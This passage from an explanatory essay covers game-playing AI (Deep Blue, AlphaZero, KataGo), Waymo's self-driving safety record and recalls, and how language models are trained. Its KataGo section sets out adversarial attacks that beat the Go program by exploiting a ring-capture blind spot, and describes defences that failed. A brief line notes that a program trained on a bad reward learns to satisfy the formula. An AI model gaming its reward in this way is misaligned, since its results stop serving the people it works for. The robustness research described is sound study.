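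The best-supported explanation is that people couldn't state much of what they knew. It fits the failures in perception and movement, and the fact that computers began to do the same tasks well once training supplied the missing rules. It doesn't explain Cyc, whose developers could easily state that noses are visible and hearts are not. In Cyc, as in GPS and the expert systems, people did most of the learning. When the domain changed, somebody had to study it and write down what the program needed. None of these programs could do that well enough for itself, and general intelligence consists of that ability. Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" makes the related point that, across the field, methods able to exploit more computing power have repeatedly outperformed built-in human knowledge.

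According to Narayanan, most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning existed by the 1980s, but the breakthrough in vision came only after people started running neural networks on graphics chips. Until then, Friedberg's other option didn't work very well either, so early researchers did not necessarily overlook an easy alternative.

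## How board-game programs win, and why the skill stays in the game

Board games let researchers try both of Friedberg's options on the same problem. IBM's engineers wrote down most of what Deep Blue needed to play chess. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, and it played better than any program whose knowledge had been written in by hand. But neither program could use its skill for anything except chess.

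### Deep Blue

Plaat explains in *Learning to Play* (2020) that classic chess programs have two parts. A search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores each resulting position. He traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, and Deep Blue still used it in 1997.

The evaluation function adds up features of the position *s* that chess players consider important, such as the pieces on the board, the safety of the king and the arrangement of the pawns:

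*v*(*s*) = *w*₁*φ*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*φ*₂(*s*) + … + *w*ₙ*φ*ₙ(*s*)

Each *φ* measures one feature, and each *w* sets how much that feature counts. The formula resembles a single unit of a neural network, except that people decided which features to include.

The search has to allow for an opponent who wants the opposite result. Suppose White is choosing between moves A and B. After A, Black has replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5 for White. After B, the possible scores are +1 and 0. A could lead to the best score, but Black would choose the reply that leads to −5, so the program plays B. If the program examines B first, it can skip any remaining replies to A once it finds the −5, because none of them could make A better than B. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, doesn't change the program's choice, and the time it saves can be used to look further ahead.

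Deep Blue ran on an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined about 200 million positions per second. Its designers tried to build in every evaluation idea they could find in chess books, along with remedies for the known weaknesses of chess computers. It lost its first match against Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but decided the search was already good enough and spent most of its time on the evaluation function. In May 1997 Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½.

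The same design did badly at Go. A Go board has 361 points, so the combinatorial explosion is much worse than in chess, and nobody could write a good evaluation function. Programs improved greatly after 2006, when researchers began to sample promising lines of play instead of checking every move, but the programs then stopped improving at the level of a strong amateur. According to Plaat, experts thought a program as good as the best professionals was at least ten years away.

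### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, by four games to one. It evaluated positions with neural networks, which learned first from records of human games and then from games the program played against itself. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), introduced AlphaZero, which used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

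AlphaZero starts with random weights and repeats four steps:

1. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, running 800 short simulations before each move.
3. The program plays one of the moves that the simulations tried most often, then does the same for the other side until the game ends.
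4. The training procedure adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to what the search and the finished game revealed.

Each simulation in step 2 follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. At every position on the way, it takes the move with the largest value of:

*Q* + *c* · *P* · √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average result of the simulations that have already tried the move, and *P* is the probability the network gave it. *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move, *N* is the total for all moves in the position, and the constant *c* sets how much the search explores. A move can therefore score well because it has worked so far, or because the network gave it a high probability and the search has hardly tried it.

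Suppose *c* = 1 and the search has tried two moves 40 times altogether:

| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 30 | 0.5 + 0.2 × √40 / 31 ≈ 0.541 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.4 + 0.6 × √40 / 11 ≈ 0.745 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has done better so far. If B's average stayed at 0.4, the search would try it 20 more times before the scores met at 0.55, and would then go back to A. If B turned out to be stronger than it looked, its *Q* would rise and the search would keep trying it.

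Step 4 reduces an error that has two main parts:

*L* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*(*a*) · log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the actual result of the game, −1, 0 or +1, so the first part is large when the network misjudged who was winning. In the second part, *p*(*a*) is the probability the network gave move *a*, and *π*(*a*) is the share that move received after the search. This part shrinks as *p* gets closer to *π*. (The full formula has a third term that keeps the weights small.) Over time, the network learns to immediately suggest moves that once took 800 simulations to find. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds still better moves.

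Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to play the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. AlphaZero then played 100 games against each of three leading programs: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and an earlier AlphaGo Zero in Go.

| Game | Practice games | Training time | Result of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
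| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses |

The training times sound short only because thousands of chips ran at once. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. During matches, though, AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

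AlphaZero is broader than Deep Blue in one respect. Deep Blue's evaluation function was useless for shogi, while Silver and colleagues used the same procedure for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes. But this fairly general procedure produced three narrow systems. They trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing learned in chess helped with shogi.

### What the designers supplied

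AlphaZero did not need human games to learn from, but it did need several things that board games make easy to provide:

- It had the exact rules, so it never had to find out what a move would do.
- Every game ended with a clear result.
- It could simulate any line of play perfectly inside the computer.
- It could practise for as long as its designers would pay for the computing time.

Smaller aids included a network whose structure matched the board's grid and a limit on the length of a game.

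DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, showed that a program could plan without being given the rules. It learned to predict the rewards that different actions would bring, and searched through those predictions instead of a perfect simulation. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games, for which it had no simulator to plan with. But it still practised on the real games, which accepted only legal moves and reported the score, and this feedback corrected the mistakes it made about the rules when planning.

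Engineers usually also have to adjust a program's settings, such as the size of the learning step, for each new kind of task. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, used one set of settings for more than 150 tasks, including video games and the control of simulated robots. It learned a model of each environment and practised partly on the model's predictions. It was also the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft without learning from human play, a task that takes a long series of steps such as making the right tools. Each task still required its own training run and a reward that somebody had to provide. Like AlphaZero, DreamerV3 is a general method for producing specialised programs, but it works on a much wider range of tasks.

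Doing without the reward is harder. Nobody has a formula that reliably scores a novel, a friendship or a government policy, and a program that trains on a bad formula will learn to satisfy it. Practising in the real world would also be slow. If each of AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go had taken an hour on a wooden board, they would have lasted about 2,400 years. Doctors and drivers can't practise like that, because some of their mistakes kill people.

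The rules also limited what these programs could plan. Every branch of AlphaGo's search was a legal move in Go, so it could not plan an action outside the game, such as phoning Lee Sedol to wake him up. A million times more computing power would have made it better at Go, but its search would still have included only legal moves.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a program that can only play Go at least understands Go fully. The program was KataGo, the strongest available to the public, which learns in mostly the same way as AlphaZero.

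The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It learned only from its own moves, so it did not copy KataGo's style. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It practised against early, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to stronger ones.

The first successful attack mainly exploited the scoring rules. The attacker left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed too early, which ended the game. Under KataGo's computer rules, the stray stones meant that the territory didn't count, so KataGo lost. People would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them before counting, so this is weak evidence of a misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000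 games.

The researchers trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and the attacker found a real weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture.

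The attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against a KataGo that ran 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo ran 10 million steps per move, which would take a powerful home computer more than an hour, the attacker still won 72 per cent of games, though only 50 were played. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Yet the attacker played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

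People could learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games. Playing without a computer's help, he then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a head start of nine stones, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players used the same method to beat several other leading Go programs.

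### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developers then started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after some further training, it used a slightly different version of the attack and won 47 per cent of its games against the repaired KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds of an arms race, in which they trained it against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. These are some of the results against attackers that used the ring:

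| KataGo's defence | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, version of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |

None of the defences in the table held against a new attacker. After the arms race, KataGo could beat the attackers from earlier rounds almost every time, but a separately trained attacker beat it in 81 per cent of games at 512 search steps per move. That attacker used less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defence, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. The table doesn't show whether KataGo was getting safer over time, because the attackers had different amounts of training.

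Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. KataGo's network builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods of points, which might make a large ring hard to follow. They trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely encounters such strange play, so training may never reveal that its way of judging groups fails on rings. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out another and did not test it directly.

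### Skill and understanding

Most beginners learn early that a group of any shape is in danger when it runs out of empty points. They can defend against the ring attack once somebody explains it. Small changes to the ring make little difference to people, but were enough to defeat versions of KataGo that had practised on thousands of similar positions. KataGo seems to have learned many ways of judging groups that work in normal games, rather than the simple principle behind them. One would expect this if its skill depended on staying close to the positions it had practised.

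The experiments are consistent with KataGo understanding something about Go. Even professionals almost never beat it with ordinary play, and it can handle an enormous number of new positions. Running more search steps also made it harder to beat, so it could find some of the knowledge it needed by searching more.

They don't show that people are free of such weaknesses either. Nobody can play thousands of games against a grandmaster who never learns from them, consulting a copy of the grandmaster's brain before each move. If somebody could, they might well find an absurd strategy that worked. The clearer difference is that a person who lost a large ring would be suspicious of rings the next day, while KataGo would keep losing to the same attack until its developers retrained it.

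### Whether skill can be bought

KataGo is a good example of Chollet's point that developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or practice. IBM relied mostly on built-in knowledge for Deep Blue, while DeepMind relied on practice for AlphaZero.

Chollet also thinks that rewarding skill at single tasks misled researchers about where to look for general intelligence. In 1973 Newell wrote that chess involved planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and many researchers assumed that a machine would need the same abilities to play well. Chollet agrees that people use these abilities in chess, and that someone who has them can learn chess and much else. But a machine that plays chess well can't necessarily learn other things. Designers who aim only to win at chess can leave out whatever the game doesn't require, and it turned out not to require general ability.

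Competitions make this worse, because they reward only what they measure. Chollet's example is Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model for a fixed dataset. The winning models are often too specialized to use on the real problem behind the contest. OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat top players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

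This is strong evidence about the finished programs, but weaker evidence about the research. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had not been used for anything outside board games. In 2022 DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that neural networks rely on. The method proved useful outside games, although people first had to turn the mathematics into a kind of game, with legal moves and a score. It is also hard to know whether researchers would have made faster progress if they had spent those years on generality instead. They might have achieved little, since nobody then had a good way to measure generality.

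### Moving the goalposts

People who built game-playing programs can reasonably complain that this argument appeared after they had won. Chess is a clear example of what McCorduck described as the AI effect. Many people thought chess required the full range of human reason until a machine played it well, and then they decided it required only calculation. An old joke defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. Chollet quotes a similar complaint from a writer named Reed, who says people would call him very bright if he beat the world chess champion.

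Reed is right that people would say this, and they would have good reason, since he would have had to learn the game. Still, the complaint is fair against critics who never say what would satisfy them. If no achievement could count as evidence of intelligence, then what machines can't do isn't evidence against it.

The KataGo experiments are harder to dismiss as a change in the standard for intelligence, because the attackers beat KataGo at Go, the game its developers built it to win. Chollet also says what a machine would have to do to demonstrate intelligence, which is to learn new skills across a broad range. He holds that skill at any other single task never demonstrates it, so board-game programs don't meet his standard.

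## Self-driving cars and the problem of rare situations

AlphaZero could practise chess for as long as its designers liked, because it had the exact rules, a perfect simulator and a clear result at the end of each game. Developers of self-driving cars have none of these. Traffic law doesn't cover a mattress on the road, and no simulator can reproduce exactly how a cyclist will react to a car edging out of a side street. Most driving is also easy, so a car can go a very long way without meeting the situations that show whether it is safe.

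Driverless taxis operate despite the problem of rare situations. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its service to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It reached this scale partly by limiting where its cars drive and having people help them remotely.

### From sensors to steering

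A conventional self-driving system starts with its sensors. Cameras pick up colours, such as those of traffic lights, but don't measure distance directly. Lidar does, by firing laser pulses and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after *t* seconds has travelled to the object and back at the speed of light, *c*, so the distance is:

*d* = *c* · *t* / 2

If a lidar pulse returns after 200 billionths of a second, the object is 30 metres away. Radar gives a coarser picture, but it measures speed directly and works in fog. Waymo uses lidar, radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras.

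The next stage, perception, turns the readings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. The software also works out where the car is on a detailed map. A prediction stage then estimates what each road user will do, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. It might estimate an 80 per cent chance that the cyclist will go straight on and a 20 per cent chance that the cyclist will turn left.

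The planning stage compares possible paths for the car and picks the one with the lowest cost. In a simple version:

cost = *w*₁ · (chance of a collision) + *w*₂ · (delay) + *w*₃ · (discomfort) + …

Suppose the car is approaching a parked van, and a child might run out from behind it. With made-up weights, a collision has a penalty of 10,000 and each second of delay has a penalty of 1. Keeping the same speed carries a 1 per cent chance of a collision, so the expected penalty is 100. Slowing down cuts the chance to 0.01 per cent but adds three seconds, so the expected penalty is 1 + 3 = 4. Waiting ten minutes for the van to leave is safe but has a penalty of 600. The car slows down because that option has the lowest expected penalty. A control stage turns the chosen path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

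### Training the driver

Early self-driving cars depended heavily on hand-written rules, such as how long to wait at a junction. Neural networks took over perception first, because nobody could write a rule for recognizing a cyclist. They later took over prediction and much of the planning. In 2019 Chollet still described self-driving vehicles as hybrids of symbolic AI and machine learning.

Dividing the work into stages makes mistakes easier to trace, but each stage can discard something that a later one needs. If the perception software reports only "pedestrian, standing still", the planning software can't take into account that she is staring at her phone. An end-to-end system avoids this by using one network to turn sensor data into a driving path, usually trained to imitate recordings of human drivers. As early as 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University trained a small network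 to steer from camera images. Tesla adopted the approach for city streets in 2024, and said in its release notes that a network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code.

Recordings of good drivers rarely show how to get back into a lane, because good drivers stay in theirs. When a network trained to imitate them makes a small steering error, the view becomes slightly unfamiliar, which can lead to a larger error and an even less familiar view. Pomerleau shifted some of his training images as if the car had drifted, and paired them with the steering that would bring it back. This works for drifting because engineers can foresee it, but they can't prepare such examples for a situation nobody has thought of.

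### Levels of automation

The engineering association SAE International classifies driving systems by how much they leave to a person:

| Level | What the system does | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervise all the time |
| 3 | Drives under certain conditions | Take over when the system asks |
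| 4 | Drives in a defined area and conditions, and stops safely if it can't continue | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives anywhere and in any conditions a person could | Nothing |

The Full Self-Driving system that Tesla sells to car owners is at level 2, despite its name, because the driver has to supervise it. Waymo's taxis are at level 4. The levels describe who is responsible and where, not how well the car drives, so a car could drive extremely well and still be at level 4 if it worked only in one city and never in snow.

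Companies usually extend these limits step by step. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to drive in four new cities without a specialist behind the wheel, at first carrying only its employees. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports a further expansion that October. A service that grows this way could cover a very large area without any of its cars being able to drive wherever a person can.

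Other companies were also running taxis by then. Tesla started a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. In China, Baidu reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025. For comparison, Waymo completed 4.08 million rides in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, according to state figures cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

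### How many miles would prove safety?

Human drivers cause many deaths in total but very few per mile, so it takes a lot of driving to show that a self-driving car is no worse. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research organization RAND. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

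If a fleet's death rate is *λ* per mile, the chance that it will drive *n* miles without a death is about *e*^(−*λn*). To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, we need enough miles that a fleet with the human rate would have had only a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a death:

*e*^(−*λn*) = 0.05

*n* = 3.0 / *λ* = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to demonstrate safety. A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale.

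By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. Waymo accumulated these miles by running a taxi service, so most of the evidence came after the public had started using the cars. The total also doesn't meet RAND's condition, because Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In one of them, in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles.

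The calculation also assumes that the driver stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* lists driverless software releases from August and November 2025, less than three months apart. A long series of slightly different versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, and an update that removes one fault could introduce another.

Less serious crashes are more common, so comparing self-driving cars with human drivers on these crashes takes fewer miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where it operates. At that rate, about 770,000 miles without an injury crash would be enough for the comparison.

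### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in five metropolitan areas. Through March 2026, it covered 220.6 million miles:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

Waymo counts every crash that meets the definition, regardless of fault. The figures for human drivers come from police reports and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

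The difference between Waymo and human drivers varies a lot with the type of crash. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 340 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 13. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 139 and 73. The difference may be smaller there because a careful driver can do little about being hit from behind.

People don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32 per cent are missing from the human data and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.91 to about 2.66 (3.91 × 0.68), and Waymo's would still be 73 per cent lower, so the adjustment can't explain most of the result.

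Other limits are harder to quantify. The analysis compares Waymo's cars with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or tired and often in an old car. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a tougher standard. Waymo has not adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night, and its cities have no significant snowfall. Waymo also did the analysis itself, though it used crash reports that the law requires and other researchers can download.

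Journals have peer-reviewed the method. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* describes a study of 56 million miles that found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's update to June 2026 covers nearly five times as many miles and reports a reduction of 95 per cent. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same city streets. It doesn't show how the cars handle rare situations, because an average over 270 million miles mostly reflects ordinary driving.

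### School buses, closed roads and floods

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo car had failed to do so (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo had also designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, a category that included school buses. Even after a car had stopped for a school bus, the software could treat the car as blocking the bus and drive on, according to the company's explanation to the regulator, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Stopping for school buses and keeping out of their way are both sensible policies, but the software gave priority to the wrong one. The builders of expert systems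 had similar trouble when their rules interfered with one another.

Waymo changed the software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. There had been no collisions. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district had counted 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Waymo maintained that its cars now did better than people in these situations. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the regulator opened another inquiry a year later because most of the violations it knew about had happened after the fix.

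Closed roads caused similar trouble. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents from early April in which Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped using freeways in May, updated its software, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways at the end of July. In November California barred its cars from freeways after a series of these incidents. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed another recall. As of 20 November, it was still working on a remedy.

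These failures are very rare compared with the number of construction zones the cars pass, which Waymo puts at more than 10,000 a day (Fox Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). But a person who had driven into one closed freeway would probably be much more careful about the next, whereas Waymo's first repair apparently didn't cover enough of the ways a freeway can be closed.

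In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) warns that a car can lose control in such water. As a sensible first remedy, Waymo made its cars safer by keeping them from driving in more of the conditions where they might meet a flooded fast road. A month later, floodwater in Atlanta held up several more Waymo cars.

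The official records describe software updates and tighter limits, but don't show whether Waymo wrote new rules or trained its networks on more examples. Either way, the school-bus and freeway repairs resemble the attempts to correct KataGo's weakness to ring attacks, because fixing known examples didn't remove the general fault. Many human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, although they usually know what the red lights mean.

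### Asking a person

When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can request help from a member of staff, who usually answers a question or suggests a path while the software continues to do the driving. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote help in California in the third quarter of 2026, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. At that rate, someone who drove 10,000 miles a year would ask for help nearly once a week. The count doesn't show how many of these stops involved anything difficult, and a car programmed to be cautious may request help it doesn't need.

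The arrangement works best when cars need help at different times. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's software treats a dead light as a four-way stop, and the cars got past more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go, and these came in faster than staff could answer, so cars stood waiting and blocked traffic. Waymo responded with a fix specific to power cuts, arranging for the cars to receive information about them so that they could cross with less hesitation.

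### Adding general knowledge

A more ambitious remedy is to give the car knowledge that didn't come from driving. Vision-language models train on pictures and text about almost everything, so they may have learned what a flood or a police cordon is even if no car in the fleet has ever encountered one. In 2024 Waymo's researchers built EMMA by adapting Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to plan a path from camera images. Its planning improved by 6.7 per cent when it first described the scene and gave its reasons in words. On a public set of driving recordings, its paths were closer to those of the human drivers than any earlier system's.

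This was a test on recordings, in which other road users can't react to what the system does. EMMA could also handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. By December 2025 Waymo was describing a combined design, in which a fast network processes the sensor data and a slower model based on Gemini helps with unusual scenes. Waymo gave the example of a burning car beside a clear lane, where a sensible driver might still turn round.

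World models, which predict how a scene will change, can supply practice instead. In February 2026 Waymo announced a simulator built on one of Google DeepMind's world models. It can generate camera and lidar data for scenes its cars have hardly ever met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. This makes rare events much easier to practise, though somebody still has to think of them, and the simulated elephant may not behave like a real one. Waymo's published crash rates cover the whole system, so we can't tell from them how much either kind of model has contributed. The school-bus and freeway problems were still going on in 2026, so general knowledge had not yet removed the need for specific repairs.

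### Does driving need general intelligence?

Elon Musk wrote in 2021 that self-driving in general would require solving a large part of real-world AI. The argument is that almost anything in human life can turn up on a road. A driver may have to make sense of a police officer's wave, a handwritten detour sign or a crowd running from something out of sight, and no list of traffic situations would include every such case.

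Chollet sets the requirement lower, since he counts level 5 driving as broad rather than extreme generalization. A car that could drive anywhere might still be unable to learn chess or make a cup of coffee, so he is right that level 5 would not demonstrate general intelligence. But the car might need to understand a great deal about the world to drive anywhere.

How much a self-driving car needs to understand depends on how often it can drive safely without understanding what is in front of it. If it detects something large and unfamiliar in its lane, it can brake without knowing whether the object is a sofa or a goat. Few other jobs allow such an easy and safe response to confusion, and a surgeon, for example, can't simply stop halfway through an operation. This is probably much of the reason driverless taxis became possible before general household robots.

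But stopping is a poor response on a freeway, on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. Better detection alone would not have prevented all of Waymo's failures. The car in San Antonio detected the water, and many of the cars in the school-bus cases stopped before they drove on. They failed to determine what the situation required, which is close to the problem of relevance that hand-written rules could not solve.

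The answer therefore depends on what "full self-driving" means. If it means having fewer injury crashes than people within a chosen area, Waymo has achieved it without a machine that most researchers would call generally intelligent. If it means coping everywhere as well as a competent person, nobody has achieved it, and we can't tell from the taxi services whether it requires general intelligence. They avoid many of the hardest conditions and rely on the general intelligence of their staff for some of the remaining problems.

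People also need much less preparation. A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours, and someone who learned in Phoenix can hire a car in London and manage to drive on the other side of the road that same afternoon. Waymo spends months preparing for each new city. Some of that is caution, which is reasonable when one software mistake can affect thousands of cars at once.

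## How training on broad data produced general learners

Waymo's researchers adapted Gemini to plan a car's path, although Google had not built the model for driving. Gemini also translates letters, writes programs and explains tax rules, and nobody wrote a separate procedure for each task. DeepMind had to train a new network for each game AlphaZero played, whereas a large language model can switch from French to algebra within a conversation. Developers get this breadth by training one network to predict text about almost everything, then training it further on instructions and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

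### Predicting text

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that the writer actually used more probable. For a text of *N* tokens, it tries to reduce the average error:

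*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token *x*ₜ given all the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, while one assigned 0.01 adds 4.61.

Learning anything that makes text easier to predict reduces a model's prediction error. After "37 + 48 =", a model that can add will predict the next text better than one that only expects a number. Knowing French helps it predict the second half of an English-French contract, and following the clues helps it predict the last chapter of a detective story. Nobody has to list these skills in advance, whereas Cyc's staff had to list common-sense knowledge.

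But the error depends only on the probabilities, not on how the model computed them. A model that has memorized "37 + 48 = 85" scores the same on it as one that can add. Most of the dispute about language models comes from this. Critics think the models mainly memorize and recombine text, while supporters think a model can't rely on memorizing alone when the text is varied enough.

### Instructions, checkable problems and tools

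A model that has only learned to predict text isn't much use as an assistant. If someone types a question, it may continue with more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers therefore also train it on examples of people following instructions well and on ratings of its answers.

Since about 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Given a mathematics problem, for example, the model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before its final answer. A program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way are usually called reasoning models.

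Training has to start with predicting text, because a network with random weights would almost never solve a mathematics problem by luck and earn a reward. R&D World quotes Brockman as saying that improving this first stage makes all the later ones easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while trying out ideas.

Tools further extend the range of tasks a model can do. When the model's output contains a request in an agreed format, the software around it can run a program or search the web and add the result to the model's input. A model that is unreliable at multiplying long numbers can then write a line of code that multiplies them correctly.

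### Learning a rule from three examples

Suppose somebody invents a toll bridge and tells a language model that the toll is 7 coins for a cart with 3 horses, 11 for a cart with 5 and 21 for a cart with 10, then asks for the toll for a cart with 8. A good model answers 17, because the toll is one more than twice the number of horses. The model can't have memorized these tolls, because the bridge was just made up. Its weights don't change during the conversation, so the examples affect the answer only as part of the input.

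Researchers call this in-context learning. It became widely known in 2020 through GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, but a few examples in the input were often enough to get it to translate, answer trivia questions or use an invented word in a sentence. Given examples of addition, it was nearly always right with two-digit numbers, right about 80 per cent of the time with three-digit numbers, and right less than 10 per cent of the time with five-digit numbers. GPT-3 had learned more than a table of sums, but it had not learned a reliable method for addition, since someone who had learned to carry digits would not get worse nearly so fast.

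The toll example also leaves room for doubt because, although the bridge is new, rules of the form "multiply and add" are all over the internet. To test whether a model can learn a task that was missing from its training, researchers have to control the training data, which is hardly possible when that data includes much of the web.

### When models stop recalling

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained small networks from scratch on artificial data instead. Each task had a hidden rule that turned eight numbers into one:

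*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise

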